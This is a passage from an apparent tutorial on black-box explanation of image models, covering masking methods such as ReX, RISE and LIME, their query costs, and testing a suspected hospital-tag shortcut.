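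Masking methods still work in principle, but they need a rule for when two answers count as the same. "The bus is red" and "It's a red bus" should probably count as one answer, while "a red vehicle" is less clear. The simplest solution is to ask a question with a few fixed answers, such as "Is the bus red? Answer yes or no." This turns the model back into a classifier, which ReX or RISE can treat like any other. However, the explanation covers only that question and may not apply to a longer description in which the model mentions the bus unprompted.

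Open-ended answers also require more computation. If the model's probabilities are available, a single run can score all the words of a given answer, so 2,000 masked images take 2,000 runs. If only the text is available, the model has to write a new answer for each masked image, with one run per token. At 50 tokens per answer, that takes 100,000 runs. If the model chooses its words partly at random, each masked image also needs several attempts, because a changed answer might otherwise be due to chance.

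### What is possible with queries alone

Suppose the hospital's vendor replaces its classifier with a much larger one and still reveals only the top label. The hospital can still use every method it could before, because ReX needs only the label and LIME can also work with it. It still cannot use Grad-CAM, CAAP or token dropping. Only the price or waiting time of each query changes.

A coarser explanation needs far fewer queries. ReX lets the user limit the work, much of which goes into fine detail. After three even splits of a 224-pixel image, the rectangles are 28 pixels wide, which may be precise enough to tell a lung from a hospital tag. This takes 3 × 14 = 42 runs for each starting split, or 210 for five, instead of about 2,000. The hospital could use some of the runs this saves to repeat the search with other masking values, since it cannot switch off activations or drop tokens and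 so has to choose a replacement value.

If the hospital already suspects the tag, it can test the tag's effect directly, without a map. Adding the tag to 100 scans and comparing the model's labels with and without it takes 200 queries, regardless of the model's size. The number of queries depends only on how precisely the hospital wants to measure the effect.

Explaining a smaller public model is not a reliable way to learn how a vendor's model works. Kelly and colleagues compared the sets of pixels that the best network from each family needed, using photographs that all of these networks had labelled correctly. The sets overlapped little, with average Dice scores between 0.14 and 0.30. Networks that need similar pixels can also give different labels. For one photograph of a living room, a ConvNeXt and an EVA network needed almost the same pixels, but one labelled it "television" and the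 other "home theater".
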